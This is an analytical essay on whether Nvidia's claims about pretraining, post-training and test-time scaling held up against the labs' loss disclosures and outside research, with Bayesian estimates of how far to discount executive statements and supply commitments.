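On the November call, Kress said that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees", partly because more capital was becoming available from other sources. Customers without an investment-grade rating would have to show that they had reliable users for the chips, though Nvidia would still help strong customers who needed financing. She also said that some guarantees would end if projects ran late or failed to raise the rest of their money, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge*.

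Shares in Nebius and IREN, two neoclouds, rose more than 10 percent overnight after the call, and CoreWeave's rose 9 percent. Nvidia had also reported strong results, so the causes are hard to separate, but investors seem to have been relieved that Nvidia's support would continue. That fits the critics' view that neoclouds depend on it. If Nvidia does provide less support in 2027, and neoclouds and labs keep ordering as much with money from other sources, their orders will be better evidence of demand.

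The value of Nvidia's guarantees also depends on its own credit. S&P Global Ratings warned in November that it might downgrade the company, partly because board members may have lost their independence (Morales, 2026, *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade*). A small downgrade would probably leave Nvidia a much safer borrower than the neoclouds it supports, but lenders might want better terms.

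The October figures also need some caution. On 4 December Nvidia said it would miss the deadline for its full quarterly filing because it had found material weaknesses in its financial controls (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). It said senior managers had failed to report relationships and to set the right tone. The board's investigation covers Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data center company that has bought Nvidia's chips. None of this shows that the revenue or the $118 billion figure is wrong. But the filing would normally contain the detailed terms of Nvidia's guarantees and commitments, and until it appears investors have only the company's shorter summary of what it had promised by the end of October.

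## How the claims compare with outside measurements

Orders show what customers will pay for, but checking whether scaling continued requires evidence about the models themselves. For years the AI labs kept most of the useful evidence private. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their models. These figures, together with research papers and independent tests, make it possible to check each of Nvidia's three scaling laws without relying on Nvidia's word.

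### Loss since 2022

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. It gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's models on code from the company's own codebase that OpenAI keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91.

The table shows some later models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosure.

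| OpenAI model | Released | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token rose from about 41 percent to 47 percent. Most of that improvement came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from o3 to Astra would have taken over six years.

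Anthropic's losses are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so the two can't be compared directly, but they follow a similar curve. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Three Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225.

The bend in OpenAI's figures could be partly an artifact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But that change came too early to explain a bend in 2026, and Anthropic's similar figures make an artifact less likely.

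Pretraining has therefore not hit a plateau, but a standard scaling law wouldn't predict this acceleration. If a lab multiplies its computing by the same factor every year, the law predicts that the loss will fall by roughly the same percentage each time, so the yearly fall gets slightly smaller. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, OpenAI must have started adding computing much more quickly, found better training methods, or both.

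### More computing or better methods?

OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to "long term research and compute investments" and a smaller part to AI automating the work. The quoted phrase combines research and compute, and OpenAI's loss figures can't separate their effects because nobody knows what loss even an ideal predictor would have on this code.

The research papers' formulas give different estimates of how much more computing it would take to get from o3's loss to Astra's, depending on the formula and the assumed floor. Kaplan and colleagues' formula, with no floor, gives about 30 times as much. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, the estimate is about 11 times if the floor is 0.5 and about 34 times if it is 0.6. These formulas describe general text, so they are only a rough guide to OpenAI's code.

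OpenAI could plausibly have increased its computing by that much. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that the company had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, roughly 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, would have needed at least 200,000 of them. Few companies would use so much of their hardware for months on one training run while they also have customers to serve, but doing so gets easier as new data centers open.

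gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation along these lines. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing in quick succession. If so, the loss fell unusually fast because OpenAI was catching up, and we should expect it to fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. gw presents this as the explanation to beat, not as established fact.

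Anthropic's disclosures point more toward better methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often much less. That limit is only about five times the estimate for GPT-4, which finished training in 2022. Outsiders had guessed far higher. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, took around 10²⁷. McCandlish said "most", so Mythos could be an exception.

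By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, lowering Anthropic's loss from 0.279 to 0.237 through more computing alone would take about 26 times as much. If the loss fell that way, and Fable 5.2 is not an exception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at most 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, which is hard to believe of a leading model in early 2025. A formula that sets a floor on the loss could give a smaller multiple, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that better methods accounted for much of the improvement.

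Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees. He and McCandlish are listed first on the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous. According to 机器之心, Kaplan now thinks that better algorithms account for most of the growth in what models can do, and that a lab might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. He also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

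Kaplan's view is good for Nvidia's sales but fits poorly with the company's explanation of them. A lab that buys chips to search for better methods may get better models, but a scaling law doesn't predict how many discoveries a thousand more chips will bring.

Google's evidence gives more support to the case for more computing. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, Vinyals wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the company had seen, but he didn't say how much computing had gone into it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the company's internal trend and attributed this to more computing and greater organizational investment, the news site Decrypt reported. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

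In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the skeptic Gary Marcus offers a third explanation for recent progress, arguing that much of it probably came from giving models tools such as code interpreters, not from scaling. Tools may well account for part of the gains on programming tasks, but they can't account for the fall in loss, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on the pretrained model alone, without tools.

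The November 2025 claim that the pretraining law "remains intact" therefore holds up in the loose sense that pretraining keeps producing better models. The labs' records do not show whether it holds in the strict sense, that more computing lowers the loss by a predictable amount when methods are held fixed. To test that, a lab would have to publish the losses of several large models trained in the same way with different amounts of computing.

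### Were the plateau reports right?

OpenAI's record also helps settle the argument of November 2024, when The Information reported that Orion was a smaller improvement than earlier generations had been. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 three months later. Its loss was 0.034 below GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been about 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, so the report was accurate by this measure.

At the time, it was unclear whether the disappointing models had fallen short of the scaling law or had reached its flatter part. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, said that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much computing power in pretraining as GPT-4. Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts that this would lower the loss from 0.91 to about 0.81. If the loss cannot go below a floor of 0.7, which is close to the highest that OpenAI's latest results allow, it would still fall to about 0.84. GPT-4.5 reached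 only 0.876. The change of tokenizer may hide some of its improvement, but OpenAI probably got less from the extra computing power than the standard scaling laws predict.

Anthropic's flat losses from mid-2024 to early 2025 also fit Bloomberg's report that the company was having trouble with its newest models. But the losses are weaker evidence than they appear, because the three Sonnet models may share one pretrained base. If they do, their losses would be the same whether or not a bigger base would have had a lower loss.

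Pretraining scaling paused for about as long as it takes to build a new generation of data centers. Transformer, citing Epoch AI, reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it could get more from each chip by using it for reasoning. Transformer argued that this apparent end of pretraining scaling was a temporary effect of scarce chips and cheaper alternatives. The figures for 2026 have supported this reading.

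The reporters were right about what was happening inside the labs, but some readers wrongly concluded that AI progress was ending. Epoch's index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when o1 came out and shortly before the reports appeared. Sutskever's claim that the gains from pretraining had leveled off fits OpenAI's released models fairly well for 2024 and 2025, but not for 2026.

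Huang's most careful claim, that developers were finding pretraining "not enough", has held up well. In the table, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no change in loss, while GPT-4.5, with its much larger pretraining run, scored only 10 points higher. His statement that pretraining scaling was "continuing" was less accurate when he made it than it became later. The loss of OpenAI's models had hardly moved since GPT-4, and it did not fall far below GPT-4.5's until 2026.

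### Falling loss and rising scores

OpenAI's models improved more slowly per month when loss was falling than when it was flat. On the index in the table, they gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, when loss was flat, and 27 points in the next 19 months, when loss fell by 16 percent. If loss were a complete measure of progress, models should have improved much faster in 2026 than before.

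In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to Pachocki's proposal that labs use it to set common limits on AI development, partly because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit between GPT-4.5's loss and o3's would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan's other two objections are about how labs would respond to a limit. They could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing the last stage of the training schedule, because customers don't pay for low loss. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Both objections are reasons to be more careful with loss figures that labs publish from now on, but they cast little doubt on figures from before anyone proposed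 a limit.

Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. A model with a better base predicts each token more accurately but may not make equally good use of a long chain of reasoning, so its scores can be lower than its loss would suggest. METR says it reviewed the research note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

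Independent measures still show rapid progress. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's own version of the index in November 2026, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for METR that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50 percent success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar and that success at programming may not carry over to other work. Both objections fairly limit what the METR figure shows, but Epoch's broader index was also rising.

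Both measures combine the effects of pretraining, post-training, longer reasoning and better tools. They are good evidence that AI is still improving, but they can't show which of Nvidia's three scaling laws is responsible for the improvement.

### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

Nvidia gave no formula for post-training scaling in early 2025, but researchers have since fitted some. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) training models on problems with checkable answers. They found that a stable training method follows an S-shaped curve:

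R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model gets right, and C is the computing used for reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the computing needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

If B is 2, a lab that has used an amount of computing M has achieved half of the available gain. With three times as much computing it achieves 90 percent, and with ten times as much, 99 percent. Using more computing on the same problems with the same method would then add almost nothing.

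The researchers tested the curve by fitting it to the first half of a long run and predicting the rest. The prediction remained accurate up to 100,000 GPU-hours, for a model with 8 billion parameters and a ceiling of about 61 percent. A buyer would want this sort of evidence, but it covers one kind of task and a run much smaller than those at leading labs.

Some changes in method raised the performance ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Post-training therefore depends partly on pretraining. A lab that has reached the ceiling can raise it with a better base model, a better method or new kinds of problems.

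In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Zelin Tan and colleagues studied a family of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a power law, like the one for pretraining, to the models' errors in mathematics. Larger models learned more from the same amount of computing, but this advantage grew more slowly as the models got bigger. In both papers, more reinforcement learning helps predictably, with diminishing returns. The shape of the curve differs between them, so it is too early to speak of a single post-training law.

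Results from commercial models are consistent with this. OpenAI said it trained o3 with about ten times as much compute as o1, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher on the index in the table with almost the same base loss. That is a substantial gain, though o3 also reasoned for longer and used better tools.

Labs could afford such increases because they had been spending so little on reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase raises the total training budget by only 9 percent if reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of it, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. A LessWrong comment, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, argues that the recent acceleration in METR's measure could be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in this way, which would have moved progress forward by less than a year.

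The labs seem to have made that gain at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

METR gives a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. According to thezvi's summary of its study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But outsiders can't easily choose between the two explanations because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration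 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Nvidia was right that more post-training improves models. Reinforcement learning produced some of the largest gains of the past two years, and researchers can now forecast some of them. But "law" was somewhat too strong a term in early 2025, and describing the law as "intact" omits the ceiling on these gains.

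### When longer reasoning helps

Evidence for test-time scaling was public before Huang described it to investors. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues had a model attempt a set of real programming problems up to 250 times each. It solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, and the rise followed a smooth curve. The 56 percent figure counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, so it depends on an automatic test to identify the right answer. Where the researchers had to choose an answer by majority vote, the gains leveled off much earlier.

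Tests of OpenAI's o3 provide one of the clearest measurements of how much a model improves when it uses more computing to answer a question. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a contest of visual logic puzzles, tested a preview version at two levels of computing. It scored 75.7 percent at the lower level and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing, a gain of about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The extra computing nearly halved the number of errors, which might matter a great deal in medicine and very little in a chatbot.

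Toby Ord compared test-time scaling with reinforcement learning in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using the charts OpenAI had published for o1. A hundredfold increase in computing at test time raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20 percent to 80 percent. A hundredfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 percent to 66 percent. By this rough comparison, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved the score about as much as a threefold increase in computing at test time. However, a lab pays for the extra computing at test time every time someone asks a question, whereas it pays for training only once.

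Models can also do worse when they reason for longer, as Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found on tasks they built for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). Some tasks were simple counting questions with irrelevant details, which distracted certain models more the longer they reasoned.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google found a more general limit. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, basing them on questions that some model had gotten wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. A model that has misread an image may reason at length from that mistake.

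The gains also seem to depend on what labs train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found that progress on most of its measures sped up around the time labs introduced reasoning models. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of work. It also notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference computing and longer reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

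If AI progress came mainly from spending more and more on each answer, further progress would eventually become unaffordable. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* examines what models cost to run on METR's tasks and finds that such spending is probably not the main source of recent progress. That is reassuring for AI progress in general, but it also implies that Nvidia's third law explains less of that progress than its executives' frequent talk of long thinking might suggest.

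Agentic scaling, which Nvidia added in 2026, has impressive results behind it, but there is little data on how results change with the number of agents. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, Live Science reported, or roughly a century of continuous work by one agent. One success at that scale doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would have been enough, or what 100,000 could do.

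Huang's claim about test-time scaling had the best public support of the three when he made it. It has held up for mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers, but it is much weaker as a general law of intelligence.

### The labs have interests too

OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe that their next models will be better, and Anthropic's shares had been trading for only two weeks when Kaplan published its loss curve. But neither lab profits from Nvidia's sales, and both would like to pay less for chips. Anthropic's statement that its best models needed surprisingly little computing makes the company look efficient, but it also weakens one of the reasons for its enormous spending. Anthropic has another motive for the disclosure, which supports its case to lawmakers. Since June 2026 it has urged them to lower the computing threshold for regulating large developers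 from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵.

OpenAI measured its loss on private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test without its permission. Microsoft had permission and reported a loss of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 base model. This shows that another company's model can be scored the same way, but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and didn't check the figures OpenAI reported for OpenAI's models.

Google has less reason than the others to support Nvidia's claims, but it sells cloud computing and designs its own AI chips, so it benefits when people believe that more computing made Gemini better. That makes its October statement somewhat weaker evidence, though Google also said in the same report that AI had not significantly sped up its research, which would have had little appeal to investors.

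### Being right and knowing more

Nvidia's executives were mostly right that AI would keep improving with more computing. That doesn't show they knew something others didn't, because progress had continued for years and anyone who expected the trend to go on would have made the same forecast in November 2024.

A better sign of private knowledge would be a specific claim that outsiders had no good reason to believe at the time and that later proved correct. Huang made no such claim in November 2024. OpenAI had already published o1's results. Huang probably knew more than most people about the next clusters, but he didn't say how much better the models trained on them would be, or when.

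Researchers at the labs had the best evidence about pretraining. In November 2024, OpenAI's researchers could see that GPT-4.5 was a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been, and some of them evidently told reporters. If Huang had seen the same figures, he would have had a reason to be more cautious about the next year. If he hadn't, his confidence rested on the labs' plans to buy chips and a general belief that they would find a way to keep making progress. That belief turned out to be correct, partly because researchers found better methods, which he could not have predicted from cluster sizes.

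A year later, Hassabis's message gave Huang real information from inside a lab, but Vinyals had publicly made much the same claim the day before. Huang's hundredfold estimate of March 2025 was more his own, but nobody can check it without a public baseline.

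## How large the discount should be

Nvidia's executives turned out to be mostly right about AI progress, but anyone who hears their next claim has to decide how far to believe it before the outcome is known. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives a way to do this:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Multiplying a reader's prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Evidence with a ratio of three would move a reader from even odds, a 50 percent chance, to odds of 3 to 1, a 75 percent chance.

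Nobody can measure the probabilities used in the rule for Nvidia, so all of those given here are illustrative. People who disagree about Nvidia can still use the arithmetic to find out which number they disagree about.

The claim also has to be definite. Here, "scaling continues" means that a lab training its next model with ten times the computing power will get a clearly better one, and "scaling has stalled" means that it won't.

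### What a statement is worth

Suppose an analyst asks Nvidia's executives whether the scaling laws are intact. If scaling continues, they say yes with probability 0.98. If it has stalled, they still say yes with probability 0.90, because they have a strong motive to say so and run little risk. The likelihood ratio of a yes is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, so a reader who was 50 percent confident that scaling continues should move to about 52 percent.

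An independent researcher who could see the labs' results might say yes with probability 0.9 if scaling continues and 0.2 if it has stalled. The ratio of those probabilities is 4.5, so a yes would move the same reader from 50 to 82 percent. On these numbers the discount is very large, since the researcher's answer raises the reader's estimate by 32 percentage points and Nvidia's raises it by two.

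A reader who finds this too harsh would have to dispute the 0.90, the assumed chance that Nvidia's executives would say scaling continues even if it had stalled. For their answer to take someone from 50 to 75 percent, that chance would have to be only about a third. The closest thing to a test suggests it is higher. In November 2024, Huang told investors that pretraining scaling was intact while OpenAI was getting a disappointing return from GPT-4.5's pretraining. He may not have known about OpenAI's results, but ignorance weakens his statement as evidence just as dishonesty would, because an executive who hasn't heard the bad news will say yes as readily as one who is hiding it.

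Under the same assumptions, the probability that Nvidia would refuse to say yes is 0.02 if scaling continues and 0.10 if it has stalled. A refusal would therefore be five times as likely after a stall, and it would lower the reader's probability that scaling continues from 50 percent to 17 percent. Nvidia's silence about scaling laws in August 2026 doesn't count as a refusal, because no analyst asked whether they still held.

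### What the commitments are worth

Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments are evidence about scaling only because they are evidence about demand, so the calculation needs two steps. Suppose Nvidia makes commitments on this scale with probability 0.8 if it privately sees strong demand, and 0.2 if it doesn't. Suppose also that demand is strong with probability 0.9 if scaling continues, and still 0.6 if scaling has stalled, because customers have other reasons to buy chips.

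Probability of the commitments if scaling continues: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Probability of the commitments if scaling has stalled: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

The likelihood ratio is 0.74 / 0.56, or about 1.3, which raises a 50 percent prior to 57 percent. This is a larger update than the statement justified, but still a small one given the $390 billion involved.

The commitments are much stronger evidence about demand itself, with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. A reader who thinks scaling is 50 percent likely to continue would start with a 75 percent probability of strong demand, halfway between 60 and 90 percent, and the commitments would raise it to 92 percent.

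Larger commitments would barely strengthen the case for scaling. Even if they proved that demand was strong, the ratio for scaling would be 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and the reader's confidence in scaling could rise no higher than 60 percent. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, while the other two probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.8.

| Reader's view | Chance of strong demand if scaling has stalled | Chance of the commitments without strong demand | Ratio for scaling | An even prior becomes |
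|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.32 | 57% |
| High margins and rising memory prices make the commitments fairly cheap | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 53% |
| Nvidia would almost never risk this much without strong demand | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Customers would buy nearly as many chips to run existing models | 0.85 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Demand would usually collapse if models stopped improving | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.31 | 70% |
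| Demand would usually collapse, and Nvidia would almost never take the risk without it | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3.63 | 78% |

In the table, the answer varies more with assumptions about why customers buy chips (51 to 70 percent) than with assumptions about how costly Nvidia's commitments are (53 to 59 percent). Nvidia's skeptics and defenders mostly argue about the commitments, but customers' reasons for buying deserve more of the attention. Nvidia's contracts are strong evidence about scaling only for a reader who believes that strong demand depends heavily on better models.

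Recent history is some evidence against the 0.2. The loss of OpenAI's released models barely improved between late 2024 and late 2025, yet NVIDIA reported that its quarterly revenue rose from $35.1 billion to $57.0 billion over about the same period. Demand evidently grew without better pretraining that year. But reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were improving models quickly, so nobody has seen what customers would do if every kind of scaling stalled at once.

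Strong demand might outlast a stall in scaling by a year or two but probably not by five, so contracts that run further into the future are better evidence about scaling. According to the schedule Tom's Hardware published, only $26 billion of the $390 billion, about 7 percent, falls due in fiscal 2030 or later.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the two ratios would be correct only if Nvidia's statements and its contracts were separate evidence, each providing information that the other didn't.

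Suppose Nvidia's executives always say that the laws are intact when they see strong demand, and say so 70 percent of the time when they don't. The statement alone then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.10, almost the same as before. But the statement and the commitments both depend on what the executives see in their orders. Someone who knows about the commitments already thinks that demand is probably strong, so the statement adds less than it would alone. Together they raise an even prior to about 58 percent, compared with the 59 percent that results from multiplying the two ratios as if they were independent.

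The error is small here because the statement was weak evidence, but it grows with repetition. A reader who heard "intact" ten times and applied the ratio of 1.09 each time would go from 50 to 70 percent confidence without learning anything new after the first time.

Customers' orders have the same problem. They are the main reason Nvidia signs contracts with suppliers, so an investor who counts the orders, the contracts and the executives' confidence as separate evidence has mostly counted the orders three times. Under the assumptions of the first example, no number of reports about demand could raise a 50 percent prior above 60 percent. Raising it further requires evidence that doesn't depend on demand, such as the labs' own loss figures.

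### Which statements deserve the most weight

Nvidia's executives make many kinds of statements on an earnings call, and applying the same discount to all of them would be a mistake. The table ranks each kind, from least weight to most, as evidence for the claim the speaker is making, which is often about sales rather than AI.

| Kind of statement | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| General claims about scaling | "The three scaling laws remain intact" | No measure or date that could prove it wrong |
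| Claims relayed from customers | The message from Hassabis that Huang described | Nvidia chooses which ones to repeat |
| Forecasts | Growth of 75 percent in fiscal 2028 | Sales may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI progress |
| Audited figures | Revenue of $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026 | They describe the past |
| Binding commitments | Supply contracts that Nvidia cannot cancel | High margins make them less risky than they look |
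| Admissions against interest | The August 2026 warning about margins | The speaker may lose less than it seems |

Some claims are too broad to test. In Nvidia's November 2025 results, Huang said that AI was "going everywhere, doing everything, all at once". He would probably have said this whatever research on AI had found.

A relayed claim can be genuine and still be weak evidence, because the speaker chose which claim to relay. Suppose Nvidia hears from 20 large customers, and each has a 30 percent chance of sending an enthusiastic message if scaling continues and a 10 percent chance if it has stalled. An enthusiastic message from a randomly chosen customer would be three times as likely if scaling continues. But if Nvidia repeats the best message it receives, it will have an enthusiastic one to repeat almost certainly if scaling continues and 88 percent of the time if it has stalled,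 so the ratio falls to about 1.14. Hassabis's message deserves somewhat more weight than this, because Huang named him in public and he could have objected.

Forecasts rank higher because investors can learn how a forecaster tends to err. Fortune (2026) reported that in February Nvidia forecast revenue of $78 billion for the quarter to April. It took in $81.6 billion, 4.6 percent more. In the other four quarters between August 2025 and October 2026, revenue beat the forecast by 4.8 to 7.3 percent. This bias is steady enough that investors can easily correct for it by adding the usual excess to a new forecast. For the current forecast of $130 billion, that would suggest revenue of $136 billion to $139 billion, though Nvidia has widened its forecast range from 2 percent either way to 3. Investors can't make the same correction to the 75 percent forecast, because Nvidia has no record of full-year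 forecasts to compare it with.

Audited figures are more reliable than anything above them in the table, but not all of Nvidia's results are audited. Outside auditors check the annual accounts, while in August Nvidia marked the tables that reconcile its accounting measures as unaudited. Commitments rank higher than audited figures only because they show what the executives expect next.

Some commitments are more relevant to scaling than others. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the November results, put Nvidia's cloud agreements and data center leases at $102 billion, up from $74 billion three months earlier. Nvidia says they support its own research, which includes developing AI models. Renting computing to build models is a bet Nvidia makes as a user of computing, unlike a contract for memory chips.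 The bet is smaller than the total suggests, though, because the earlier $74 billion seems to include $20 billion of leases that Nvidia expected to hand over to other companies, and the clouds it rents from are often customers for its chips.

### The margin warning

People rarely say things against their own interests unless they believe them, which is one reason American courts accept some secondhand statements of this kind as evidence. An executive is unlikely to announce bad news that isn't true, so an admission can have a very high likelihood ratio.

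Kress made one on the August 2026 call. Investors were used to a gross margin of 75 percent, and she told them to expect about 74 percent in the next quarter, 71 to 72 percent in the one after, and 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028. Memory had become much more expensive. She said the company wanted to "be direct about this rather than let it linger as an open question", according to NVIDIA's transcript. If revenue reaches $741 billion in fiscal 2028, a margin of 72.5 percent instead of 75 would reduce gross profit by about $18.5 billion.

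The warning was therefore strong evidence that memory costs were rising and would keep rising, but it was much less of a sacrifice than the $18.5 billion figure suggests. Kress could have hidden the fall for only a few months before it showed in the results, and shareholders might then have sued. She also gave the warning on the same day as the forecast of 70 percent growth, and the shares rose overnight.

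So far the warning has been too pessimistic. Nvidia reported a margin of 74.8 percent for the October quarter, above the top of the range Kress had given. That fits the company's habit of setting targets it can beat, and a warning that makes the next result look good partly serves the speaker's interest. Kress had forecast the larger fall for the current quarter, and she repeated that forecast in November.

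She had also offered an explanation, saying that tight memory supply was "a symptom of the same demand surge" that was driving Nvidia's growth. The fall in margins hurt Nvidia, but the explanation helped it, so a listener shouldn't trust the explanation more just because the news about margins was credible. The explanation may well be right, but it deserves only as much weight as an ordinary claim about demand.

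This has little to do with scaling, but it suggests that Kress will give investors specific bad news before she has to, which is a reason to take her other specific figures seriously. An admission about scaling would be more useful. Huang came closest in November 2024, when he said that pretraining was "not enough", though saying so did him little harm.

### Did Nvidia's researchers argue against its interest?

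*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from Nvidia's research division, looks like a better candidate. It argues that developers use large models in agents far more than they need to. It defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one person's agent, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

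"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" gives three main reasons to prefer small models. Agents mostly do narrow, repetitive work, such as filling in a request to another program, and recent small models are good enough at it. Developers can retrain a small model for one such job in a few GPU-hours, so that it always answers in the format the program expects. A model with 7 billion parameters also costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 billion to 175 billion. Developers would still use large models for open conversation and difficult reasoning.

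The researchers estimated that small models could handle about 40, 60 and 70 percent of the requests that three open-source agents send to large models. They based these estimates on what each agent uses its model for and didn't report testing the replacements.

An obvious objection is that scaling laws predict a larger model will outperform a smaller one of the same generation. The researchers accepted that the laws "remain observed", but replied that studies of them usually hold a model's design fixed and leave out retraining for a particular task. A small model can also use extra computing to reason for longer and still be cheap to run. They left open another objection, that big shared data centers might run large models so efficiently that the savings from using small ones disappear.

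If the researchers are right, agents need much less computing. If every request to a large model used the same amount of computing, moving 40 percent of them to models that use a tenth as much would cut an agent's computing by 36 percent, and moving 70 percent to models that use a thirtieth as much would cut it by 68 percent. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the easiest requests to move are likely to be short ones. Even so, this sounds like bad news for a company that sells computing.

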